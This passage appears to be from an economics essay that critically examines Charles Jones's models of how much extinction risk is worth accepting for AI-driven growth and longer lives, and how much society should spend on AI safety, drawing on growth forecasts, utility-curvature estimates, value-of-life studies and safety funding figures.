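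Investors seem to expect a larger effect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms spent on capital in 2025, and from forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. Firms that invest on this scale risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter find that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending. This figure reflects what investors seem to believe, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before. It also applies to one sector, so it does not translate directly into growth for the whole economy.

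### What experts forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) reports the best recent survey. By the Forecasting Research Institute's count, the respondents included 69 economists, 52 specialists who work on AI in companies or in policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 ordinary Americans. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If the whole difference is due to AI, AI would add roughly half a percentage point to annual growth.

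Karger's team also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts' forecasts of GDP growth rose only to around 4%, even though this is the scenario in which one would most expect explosive growth. Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary of the survey gives the economists' forecasts as 3.3% for 2030 and 3.5% for 2050, with total factor productivity growing at 2.5% by then, up from 1% today.

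GDP growth of 3.5% is roughly 3% per person, and at that rate Jones's central case gives a risk cutoff of 1.5%. A planner who trusts the superforecasters on extinction would still build AI, but a planner who trusts economists on growth and AI researchers on danger would not, because the researchers' 5% estimate is more than three times the cutoff. Karger's team did not ask about medical gains, and including them could change this answer.

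*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of published growth estimates largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence when most economists do not. Karger's results are evidence against this explanation, because economists told to assume extremely capable AI still predicted growth that the US has seen before. The summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts to disagreement about AI capabilities. The rest is mostly disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, so faster AI progress would not necessarily bring the forecasts closer together.

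A few respondents expected explosive growth. The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave a median forecast of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, about nine times the economists' figure. In Jones's central case, replacing the economists' forecast with this one raises the cutoff from 1.5% to 6.3%, which reverses the decision at a 5% risk. Neither forecast can be based on a historical example, because no economy has ever had machines that do most human work. The record of past technologies favors the economists' forecast, since electricity and computers transformed work while US growth stayed near 2%. But people still had to do the thinking with those technologies, and Growiec and Prettner assume AI will change that.

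### What the productivity data can tell us

Faster growth should eventually appear as more output per hour of work. In the US, output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average annual rate both since 1947 and since late 2019, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and is somewhat faster than the 1.5% average between 2007 and 2019.

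In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They do think large and lasting effects are likely later. In February, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a Stanford expert's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025. But the Bureau's August figures show that growth in business productivity fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025.

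A single quarter's productivity growth is weak evidence for either view. US productivity grew at an annualised rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, 1.4% in the second and, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), 3.6% in the third. With swings this large, a boost of half a percentage point would take years to detect. A jump to 10% growth would be obvious within a year, and the data show that this has not happened yet.

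GDP is harder to interpret because AI is raising demand before it raises the economy's capacity to produce. Data centres and their equipment now absorb about 2.5% of US GDP. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the part of this spending above its earlier trend, 1.3% of GDP. Because he assumed that the US imports three quarters of it, and imports do not add to US GDP, the buildout raises the level of GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Furman also sees signs of higher productivity, but he calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his simulation.

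His 0.3% is a rise in the level of GDP that comes from spending, and in his model most of it would reverse if the spending stopped, so it is not an estimate of the benefit that growth-risk models need. Even if the rise were permanent and all went to consumption, it would justify a risk of only about 0.02% in Jones's central case.

Weak productivity data are also poor evidence about growth in the 2030s. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first have to retrain staff and redesign their work, and official statistics mostly record that effort as a cost. Measured productivity can therefore stall or dip before it climbs, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026) applies this idea to AI. But productivity would also start flat if the technology had no large benefits to come. The 2026 data should therefore make a planner more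 confident that the boost comes late, and only slightly more confident that it is small. In Jones's central case, a ten-year delay lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 3.3%, while using economists' growth forecasts lowers it to 1.5%.

### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer, and this possibility moves Jones's cutoff more than any growth rate does, because utility within a year has a ceiling while the number of years has no comparable limit. If AI halves mortality and also brings 10% growth, the planner's discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the cutoff to 29%. The constant stream of sevens is then worth 7/0.015, or 467, instead of 350.

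Much smaller improvements also matter. Cutting mortality by a tenth, to 0.9%, gives a cutoff of 9.7% with extra growth and 5.2% without it. In this model, living about 11% longer is therefore worth slightly more than having consumption grow at 10% forever.

There is little evidence for any particular figure. Jones argues that AI capable of 10% growth would surely bring medical advances too, and he cites protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images. These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but none of them shows a measured fall in death rates, and Jones presents the halving of death rates as an assumption. Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years is also an assumption about what superintelligence could do.

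Jones's halving of the death rate is also more ambitious than it sounds. In his model the risk of death is the same at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult life, so halving them at every age would give a 68-year-old the death rate of a 60-year-old and add only about eight years to the average life. Eight extra years in Jones's model correspond to a cutoff of about 8.5%. A cutoff of 29% would require AI to slow ageing itself, a much stronger claim than that it will help to cure cancer and heart disease.

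Timing matters less for longer lives than for growth. If mortality halves ten years after AI arrives, perhaps because new treatments need trials, the cutoff is still about 26%. Longer lives can raise the cutoff much more if the distant future gets more weight. In Jones's singularity case, a much lower discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. Without medical gains, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the planner has a longer future to lose.

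These large numbers depend on how many people are born. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the welfare of all the additional people. He tests this with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and the future is not discounted. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. But if births fell until the population was no larger than it would have been without AI, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would place no value on longer lives, and the cutoff would return to 4.9%. For a planner who counts only people already alive and discounts their future at 1% a year, the cutoff would still be 29%.

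## How much extra consumption is worth compared with staying alive

Two parameters, the curvature γ and the constant ū, set the fixed rate at which all the cutoffs so far trade extra consumption against survival. The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive at all. The two parameters are easy to confuse because a high value of either makes the planner more cautious. Economists need separate evidence for each, since someone can want very much to stay alive and still benefit a lot from a pay rise.

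### From the utility constant to the value of a life-year

Nobody can observe ū, so modellers choose it to match the value of a life-year:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The bottom of the fraction is a year's consumption, valued at what the last dollar is worth. If utility rose in a straight line from zero, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth what the person spends in it. v is normally higher because the first dollars buy food and shelter and do far more good than the last. Jones notes that v shouldn't be below 1, since people have to be alive to consume and so would surely value a year of life at least as much as that year's consumption.

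For the utility function in Jones's model, the ratio works out as

v = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

With today's consumption set to 1, ū is therefore v + 1/(γ−1). When γ is above 1, ū is also the ceiling on utility, because the consumption term in the function is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer. Today's utility is 6 at any curvature, and infinite riches would add only 1/(γ−1). Jones's cutoffs follow the ceiling down:

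| Curvature (γ) | Utility today | Ceiling (ū) | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Readers can check the singularity column by hand. With a curvature of 2, people already have 6 of a possible 7 units of utility, so one-seventh of the maximum is missing. Ordinary growth of 2% would make up half of that after discounting, leaving one-fourteenth, or 7.1%, for AI to add. With a curvature of 3, one-thirteenth is missing, and ordinary growth would make up two-thirds of it.

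With curvature at 2 and growth at 10%, the cutoff is 8.7% when v is 3, 4.9% when v is 6 and 2.6% when v is 12. Doubling v roughly halves the cutoff because it raises the amount at stake without changing the gain from AI, which is 16.7 in all three cases.

Because v rises with consumption, rich and poor people should disagree about how much AI risk to accept, even if they have identical preferences. In the central case, an American with half the average consumption would accept a risk of up to 10%, while one with twice the average would accept only up to 2.4%. A model with a single planner does not represent this disagreement.

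### Estimates of curvature

Some estimates of γ, the curvature of utility, come from how much people work. If someone's pay rises by 1%, each hour of work earns 1% more, which is a reason to work longer. But the person is also 1% richer, so each extra dollar is worth γ% less to them. If γ were well above 1, people would cut their hours sharply when wages rise, but they don't. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this logic to 33 sets of labor supply estimates. The implied γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78.

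Working may make people want to consume more, which would make the curvature look lower than it is. Chetty estimates an upper limit for this effect from how much spending falls when people stop working, which is less than 10% after a job loss and less than 15% at retirement. Assuming a 15% fall raises the average curvature only to 0.97. A curvature much above 2 would require wage rises to reduce work more than any of the studies found.

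Saving behaviour points to a higher number. People whose utility is very curved dislike a year of plenty followed by a year of want, so they won't shift much spending between years to earn a better interest rate. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of this willingness to shift from 169 studies. Researchers had too often left out negative and insignificant results, which raised the average by about 0.5. The corrected average for people who own financial assets is 0.3–0.4. In Jones's utility function curvature is one divided by this figure, or about 2.5 to 3.3. (The corrected average from economy-wide data is zero, which would make curvature infinite and is hard to take literally.)

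Economists also infer curvature from how people divide their money between risky and safe assets. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) gathers 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time. Corrected for publication bias, these estimates average 1 in economics and 2–7 in finance. An earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), estimates that publication bias exaggerates risk aversion about seven-fold, and finds that modellers most often assume a value of 10. Selective publication therefore makes curvature look too low in the saving studies and too high in the risk studies.

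The value of a statistical life offers another check on γ, the curvature of utility. In Jones's utility function, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life-year by γ + 1/v per cent, or about 2.2% when γ is 2 and v is 6. Kaplow's *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* points out that the measured response is only 0.5–0.6%, which is hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts the response at 0.5–0.7% within the United States and just above 1% elsewhere. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use 1%. If the response were 1% at every income, v would stay at 6 however rich people became, and γ would be 0.83.

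These values of γ give very different cutoffs when everything else in the running example stays the same:

| Evidence | Curvature | Cutoff, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, average | 0.71 | Any risk short of certainty |
| Value of a statistical life rising in line with income | 0.83 | 80% |
| Attitudes to risk, economics average | 1 | 36% |
| Hours of work, highest estimate | 1.78 | 6.5% |
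| Saving by people with financial assets | 2.5–3.3 | 1.5–2.9% |
| Attitudes to risk, finance averages | 2–7 | 0.3–4.9% |
| Most common assumption in risk studies | 10 | 0.14% |

In the top row, utility grows by 2.9% a year, faster than the 2% discount rate, so the future with AI has infinite value and the planner will accept almost any risk of catastrophe to get it. In the bottom row, the planner rejects AI even at the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38%.

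These studies may not be measuring the same thing, so choosing the best-measured value may not be enough. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) gave the same people several kinds of hypothetical choice. One question was whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like theirs than $4,000 would to a family with twice the income. Someone who thinks the two would matter equally has a curvature (γ) of 2. The median curvature ranged from 0.6 to 13.2 across the kinds of choice, lowest for moving purchases between years and highest for giving money to grown-up children. The sample was small, 278 Americans telephoned in 2005, and the questions were hard. Still, Kimball and colleagues have decent grounds for rejecting a single γ for all purposes.

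The build-or-forgo decision depends mainly on how much better off people are at 10 or 50 times today's consumption, and so on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. People can dislike a risky portfolio for other reasons, and Chetty concludes that falling marginal utility plays only a secondary part in the high risk aversion that many studies find. If so, the hours-of-work evidence is the most relevant, and it favours a curvature near 1 and a cutoff far above 4.9%.

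Jones prefers values above 1 partly because, at 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk except certain extinction. He finds this unappealing, as would most people, but that is a judgement about which gambles are acceptable, and data on wages or savings cannot confirm it.

### Estimates of the value of a life-year

Jones's v of 6 rests on a value of a statistical life of $10 million, but estimates of that value vary a lot. The OECD recommends $8.5 million for the United States. *The Value of Statistical Life* combines six meta-analyses and estimates $7.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. Under Jones's conversion, v is 1.5 at the low end of that interval and 7 at the high end, and the cutoff falls from 14% to 4.3%.

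Publication bias could push v lower still. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for it reduces the average estimate from wage studies by 70–80%. The same reduction to Jones's $10 million would give a v between 1.25 and 1.9 and a cutoff of 12–16%. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates*, looked at studies that ask people what they would pay, and attributed about 90% of the average value to this bias. A 90% cut would lower Jones's v to about 0.6, which is below the floor of 1, so a correction that large can't be right for his figure.

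Viscusi, in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates*, found no statistically significant bias in US wage studies that use a newer and fuller count of deaths at work. These studies are the closest to what Jones needs, so the 70–80% correction is probably too large for his purposes.

Some other choices in the conversion raise v. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation now uses $13.7 million. With the $56,000 of consumption from Jones's later paper, that gives a v of 6.1, almost exactly his original value. Dividing by 40 years also assumes that people value a year of life four decades away as much as this one. If they discount future years at 3%, the same $10 million implies about $430,000 a year, which gives a v of nearly 11 and a cutoff of 2.9%.

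I would guess that a v between 3 and 11 covers most defensible choices, which keeps the cutoff between about 3% and 9%. That is a much smaller range than the one for curvature. (The multiples implied by Growiec and Prettner's utility constant lie far above any of these estimates.)

### Stretching the estimates to fifty-fold riches

Most evidence on curvature comes from ordinary changes in pay and savings, while 10% growth makes people 50 times as rich within 40 years, and curvature may differ for changes that large. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* offers one reason: people are tied to costly commitments, such as a house, so a moderate loss of income falls entirely on whatever else they buy. Utility is then more curved for moderate changes than for large ones, and estimates from moderate gambles overstate the curvature that matters for AI. Data on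 hours of work over the past century, which cover a much larger rise in income, suggest slightly more curvature than the shorter studies do, though still no more than about 2.

Applying Jones's formula to past consumption is a harsher test. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative below one-seventh of today's US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. At 2% growth, US consumption passed that level in the 1920s, so the formula implies that everyone before then would have been better off dead. Yet people far poorer than this pay to avoid risks to their lives. *Income Elasticities* puts the average value of a statistical life in the lowest-income countries at $107,000. Logarithmic utility does much better on this test because it turns negative only below about $100 a year, but it has the problem with infinite consumption that discouraged Jones from using it.

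The formula implies that a person 50 times as rich as today's average American would value one more year of life at 349 years' worth of consumption. With logarithmic utility, the figure is about 10. No data can settle which figure is closer to the truth, and the OECD warns that its extrapolations are especially uncertain at very high incomes.

The models also assume that people will spend their new wealth on much the same things. Trammell argues in the abstract of *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that standard models typically understate the welfare benefits of growth for this reason. To illustrate, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that utility levels off as people get more horses, and might conclude that further growth would add little to welfare, which would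 be wrong if the society went on to invent other goods.

Trammell and Jones have since tried to measure the effect. They treat utility as a sum over all available goods, each with its own ceiling, so every new good raises the overall ceiling. The banker Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic. To estimate how far the ceiling has risen, they use the fact that the value of a statistical life equals lifetime utility divided by the marginal utility of consumption. Interest rates reveal how fast marginal utility changes, which gives

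growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + time preference − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024 these were 6.0%, 1% and 4.7% a year, so lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly seven-fold over the period. The usual method, which keeps the utility function fixed, implies that it roughly doubled.

The result is fragile. With an interest rate 4 percentage points above that on Treasury bills, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility fell by more than half. Even in their baseline, it fell by about a fifth between 1980 and 2024, which is hard to believe of a period that brought the internet and better cancer treatment. But the idea could matter a great deal for AI. If AI brought new goods that raised the ceiling in Jones's central case by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 13.7%. If the same goods would have arrived 20 years later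 without AI, the cutoff would be 7.5%.

### From small personal risks to everyone's death

The evidence on v comes from small risks. A typical American worker has a yearly chance of dying on the job of 3 or 4 in 100,000, and a 5% risk of extinction is more than a thousand times larger. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 5% risk of death would be worth $500,000, which most people don't have. The planner's problem is different, because people receive extra consumption from AI in return for accepting the risk. Whether any amount is enough again depends mainly on curvature. With a curvature of 2 and no expected growth, no sum of money would persuade a person to accept a risk of death above one in seven. Economists can't check this with wage studies, since ordinary jobs are nowhere near that dangerous.

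Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths, such as the loss of a tenth of the population, because it leaves no survivors to mourn, rebuild and have children. Whatever people hoped would outlast them is lost too.

This extra loss is easy to add to Jones's model. If the planner considers extinction twice as bad as the welfare loss the model already counts, the cutoff halves to 2.4%. At ten times as bad, it is 0.5%. The multiple is hard to choose because some of the fear of extinction is about future generations, and the planner already counts them, since births lower the discount rate. A multiple that included them would count the same loss twice.

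A model can also make the planner averse to risk over population size. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony starts with a version where AI brings a singularity and longer lives, and the planner accepts a 30% risk of extinction. If AI also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepts 52%. Making welfare logarithmic in population lowers that to 36%, and a more curved function lowers it to 8%. Aversion to losing the whole population therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious answer, because the same functions also reward a larger population.

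The usual defence of Jones's approach is that governments already value deaths this way. Regulators add up what individuals would pay to reduce their own risks, and the OECD advises against adjusting the value for the type of risk. This ties the planner's values to choices people make, and it stops analysts from adding a premium for the dangers that worry them most. But regulators developed the practice for hazards such as air pollution, where society survives whatever they decide. The practice is a reasonable starting point for valuing extinction risk, but the cutoffs it produces are probably too high for anyone who thinks humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of the people in it.

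## How much safety spending lowers the risk

The planner in Jones's build-or-forgo model can accept the risk from AI or avoid it, but can't reduce it. Governments and companies can try to reduce it by paying for safety research, testing and security. Even a small reduction might change the decision whether to build, because a 5% risk is only just above the 4.9% cutoff. How much they should spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

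Jones describes this in his paper on safety spending with one equation:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and x is the share of GDP that society spends on safety each year. The parameter φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, remains no matter how much society spends, perhaps because some developers will ignore what safety researchers discover. The parameter α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α by choosing a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

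In his baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are 0.5. Spending a year's GDP on safety then cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending cuts it below 0.5%. The *total effectiveness* of spending two years' GDP is 0.375 percentage points. The *average effectiveness* is half of that, or about 0.19 points per year of GDP. The *marginal effectiveness* is the reduction from the latest addition, which falls from 0.25 points for the first year's GDP to 0.125 for the second. A planner deciding whether to expand a programme needs the marginal figure, which can be close to zero even when the programme has greatly reduced the risk.

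### Jones's spending rule

In this model AI is coming anyway, and the danger arrives once, at the end of a period of T years. The planner chooses spending to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where y is income, V is lifetime utility after the danger has passed, and β discounts it to the present. Spending a little more costs u′(c) in lost consumption and gains −δ′(x)βV in extra chance of survival. The planner stops where the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

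s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

where s is the share of GDP spent on safety and the value of life is in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. Optimal spending therefore reflects effectiveness, risk and the value of life multiplied together, and if any of them is zero, so is spending.

For a rough estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk and values a life at 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). He thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8% of GDP. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* puts two question marks over the 0.01, which is fair, since Jones offers no data for it.

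The full solution sets T at ten years. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left by then instead of 40, which with discounting lowers the value of life from 180 to about 122. With ξ at 0.5, α is 6.93, and the optimum satisfies

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − s)²

The two sides are equal at s = 15.8%. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Case | Spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left | Share of removable risk removed |
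|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% | 67% |
| Risk halved (δ₀ = 0.5%) | 8.3 | 0.39% | 44% |
| Less is removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9 | 0.93% | 33% |
| More is removable (φ = 0.8) | 20.8 | 0.39% | 76% |
| Spending less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.93% | 15% |
| Spending more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 | 0.57% | 87% |

Spending falls when ξ drops to 0.2, because with poor technology each dollar achieves too little to justify much sacrifice. It also falls when ξ rises to 0.8, because the first dollars then remove most of the removable risk and leave little for further spending to reduce. Spending peaks at 15.9% when ξ is about 0.47, almost exactly Jones's baseline. Raising φ causes no such reversal, because it increases the risk that spending can remove.

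The planner spends nothing if even the first dollar isn't worth giving up. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is what people would give to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline it is 60% of a year's GDP (0.5 × 1% × 122, rounded), so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. A fivefold fall in either φ or ξ lowers it to 0.6, and the planner spends nothing. The approximation reaches zero once either parameter falls below about 0.17. Under the exact formula the fall has to go a little further, to below 0.12 for φ or 0.15 for ξ. These are not extreme values for parameters that nobody has measured, and about a third of Jones's simulations do end at zero.

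### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

Jones's planner spends nearly four times what the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP at Jones's own value of life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The parameter α is based on ten years of spending, but the utility cost covers only one of those years and is compared with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. Jones states in his August 2025 slides that spending a year's GDP cuts the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth about 0.3 years of GDP, which is less than it costs. The rough answer of 1.8% has the same flaw, because it is 1.8% of a single year's consumption, or 0.18% a year over a decade. Jones does spread the cost in his introduction, where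 he converts a willingness to pay of a little over one year's income into 5% a year for two decades.

If the planner pays for all ten years, the benefit of the first dollar is only 0.42 times its cost, and the planner spends nothing in the baseline or in any other row of the table. Of all the variations in the paper, only the one that gives some weight to a future generation still justifies any spending, at about 5% of GDP instead of the published 29.5%.

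This correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the planner still spends 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk and 8.3% at the AI researchers' median of 5%. The planner spends nothing unless the risk exceeds about 2.4%, so Jones's argument that even a 1% risk justifies enormous spending fails, at least with these values of φ and ξ.

The shape of the curve matters too. Jones's exponential form makes the first billion dollars barely more productive than the hundredth billion. In most research fields the best projects come first and returns fall much faster. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes square-root returns for the half of safety learning that needs dedicated computing power, so that quadrupling the compute doubles the learning from it. Suppose that money worked this way in Jones's model, with a full year of GDP still eliminating half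 the removable risk and α multiplying the square root of spending. The first dollars would then do far more. The table shows what each version implies, and only the 15.8% in the top row is Jones's own figure:

| Risk without spending | Jones's method | All ten years charged | All ten years charged, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% | 8.6% |

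The 0.3% is close to the figure in a more modest claim from Jones's slides, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. With square-root returns, that claim still holds after the correction.

As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more on computer security than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection. The same limit applies to Jones's curve. The expected loss from the removable part of his baseline risk is about 0.61 years of GDP, and 37% of that, spread over ten years, is 2.2% of GDP a year. No value of ξ can justify spending more than this at a 1% risk with half of it removable. The limit could fail if safety research needed a huge investment before it had any effect.

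In the build-or-forgo example, with φ and ξ at 0.5, spending about 9% of one year's GDP on safety before the decision would lower a 5% risk to 4.85%, and the planner would then build AI instead of refusing it. If φ were zero, no amount of safety spending would change the decision.

### What could pin down φ and ξ

Nobody has measured either parameter, so in his simulations Jones draws φ from anywhere between 0 and 1 and ξ from between 0 and 0.99, which is nearly every value they could take. The data therefore barely constrain the part of the model that matters most for setting a budget.

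Jones's main comparison is Covid-19. Facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stayed at home. If people would pay at the same rate to avoid a 1% risk from AI, they would spend about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a death rate of 0.44%.

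The pandemic response is decent evidence that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, but it is little help in estimating φ or ξ. It is easy to understand how staying at home reduces infections, and nobody knows of an equivalent for AI. The 0.3% also seems to count deaths that happened despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the precautions prevented. Jones says there is little sense that the 4% loss of output was optimal, and he asks readers not to dwell on the analogy.

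Asteroid defence is a closer match, because a large enough impact could kill everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) works out what American spending on asteroid defence implies about the value of a life. She puts the yearly risk of an impact fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, and the country spent $3 billion on it, by a generous estimate. Spread over 340 million people, the spending is about $9 each, which implies a value of $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

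With the lower figure, the left side of Jones's zero-spending condition is 0.3, so even his published method implies spending nothing. But low spending may be a mistake rather than a considered judgement. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suggests that people struggle with very small probabilities, and accepts Jones's core conclusion that society should invest significantly in AI safety.

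She also raises a free-rider problem, which a single planner wouldn't face. A country that pays for protection against extinction protects every other country too, so each has a reason to let others pay. Only the United States and Europe spend meaningfully on protection against asteroids, for example. The incentives are worse with AI, because a country that skips the precautions may also gain economically.

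Researchers can test whether asteroid defence works, but they have no comparable test for AI safety. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Astronomers can also count the large asteroids they have found and compute where each one is going. Together, these give something like a measured ξ. An AI lab can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, but nobody knows how to convert that rate into a probability of extinction.

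Expert judgement could fill part of the gap. Forecasters usually give one probability of catastrophe, but a model of safety spending needs at least two, at different budgets. The closest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which judged that outside assessment and a cap on risk would lower the danger from 75% to 40%. If so, at least 47% of the risk is removable, which is close to Jones's φ of 0.5. The agreement is probably a coincidence, though, because the Project was judging rules that would slow AI companies down, while Jones's φ concerns spending.

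Gan builds his model on the same judgement. He assumes that a 12-month pause would produce the fall from 75% to 40% and solves for the productivity of safety research that this requires. This implies that a month of research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3% of every later hazard. In the model, raising that share from 5% to 14.8% by diverting compute from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. These numbers only restate the original opinion in other units, so they are not estimates of effectiveness. Gan writes that hitting the target does not validate the assumed returns to safety compute.

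Measuring how much safety spending lowers the risk would require, among other things, data on how much particular safety projects reduce the hazard that assessors assign to a model. Publications and benchmark scores can't replace these data, because a field can produce many of both without making anyone safer.

### Whether safety is a separate purchase

Lashkari also argues that the costs were well defined with Covid, whereas the nature of an investment in AI safety is much less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison, because its probabilities and harms are easier to describe. The United States devotes about 0.6–1.2% of its spending to preventing or reducing climate change. That share is evidence about political willingness to pay, but like the Covid and asteroid comparisons, it leaves ξ unknown.

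He also doubts that anyone can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development. Most measures that safety researchers propose affect how AI is built, so a planner who buys more safety usually also gets slower or different AI. The cost of these measures then includes lost growth, which Jones's x leaves out.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Gan tests how much this matters by modeling a regulator who must fix the split of compute before learning how safety research works. If safety work has no effect on capability, not knowing its productivity raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points at his main budget. If it speeds up capability, risk can be 5.9 points higher than under a regulator who knew.

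Gan's regulator has a fixed budget and wants to use all of it, however productive the research is. Jones's planner has to choose the size of the budget, and that choice depends almost entirely on how productive safety research is, so the small first number is not good news for Jones.

Lashkari asks whether a planner who can't assign probabilities should prepare for the worst plausible case. Doing so means spending more if the planner is unsure about δ₀. But if the uncertainty is about φ, the worst case is that spending can't remove any of the risk, so the best budget is zero.

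### What the world spends now

The 2026 figures are incomplete but show rapid growth. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and field-building, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $1.9 billion for 2026, up from less than $0.6 billion in 2025. Many of Manifund's figures are best guesses, and the total counts some money twice because one funder gave it to another.

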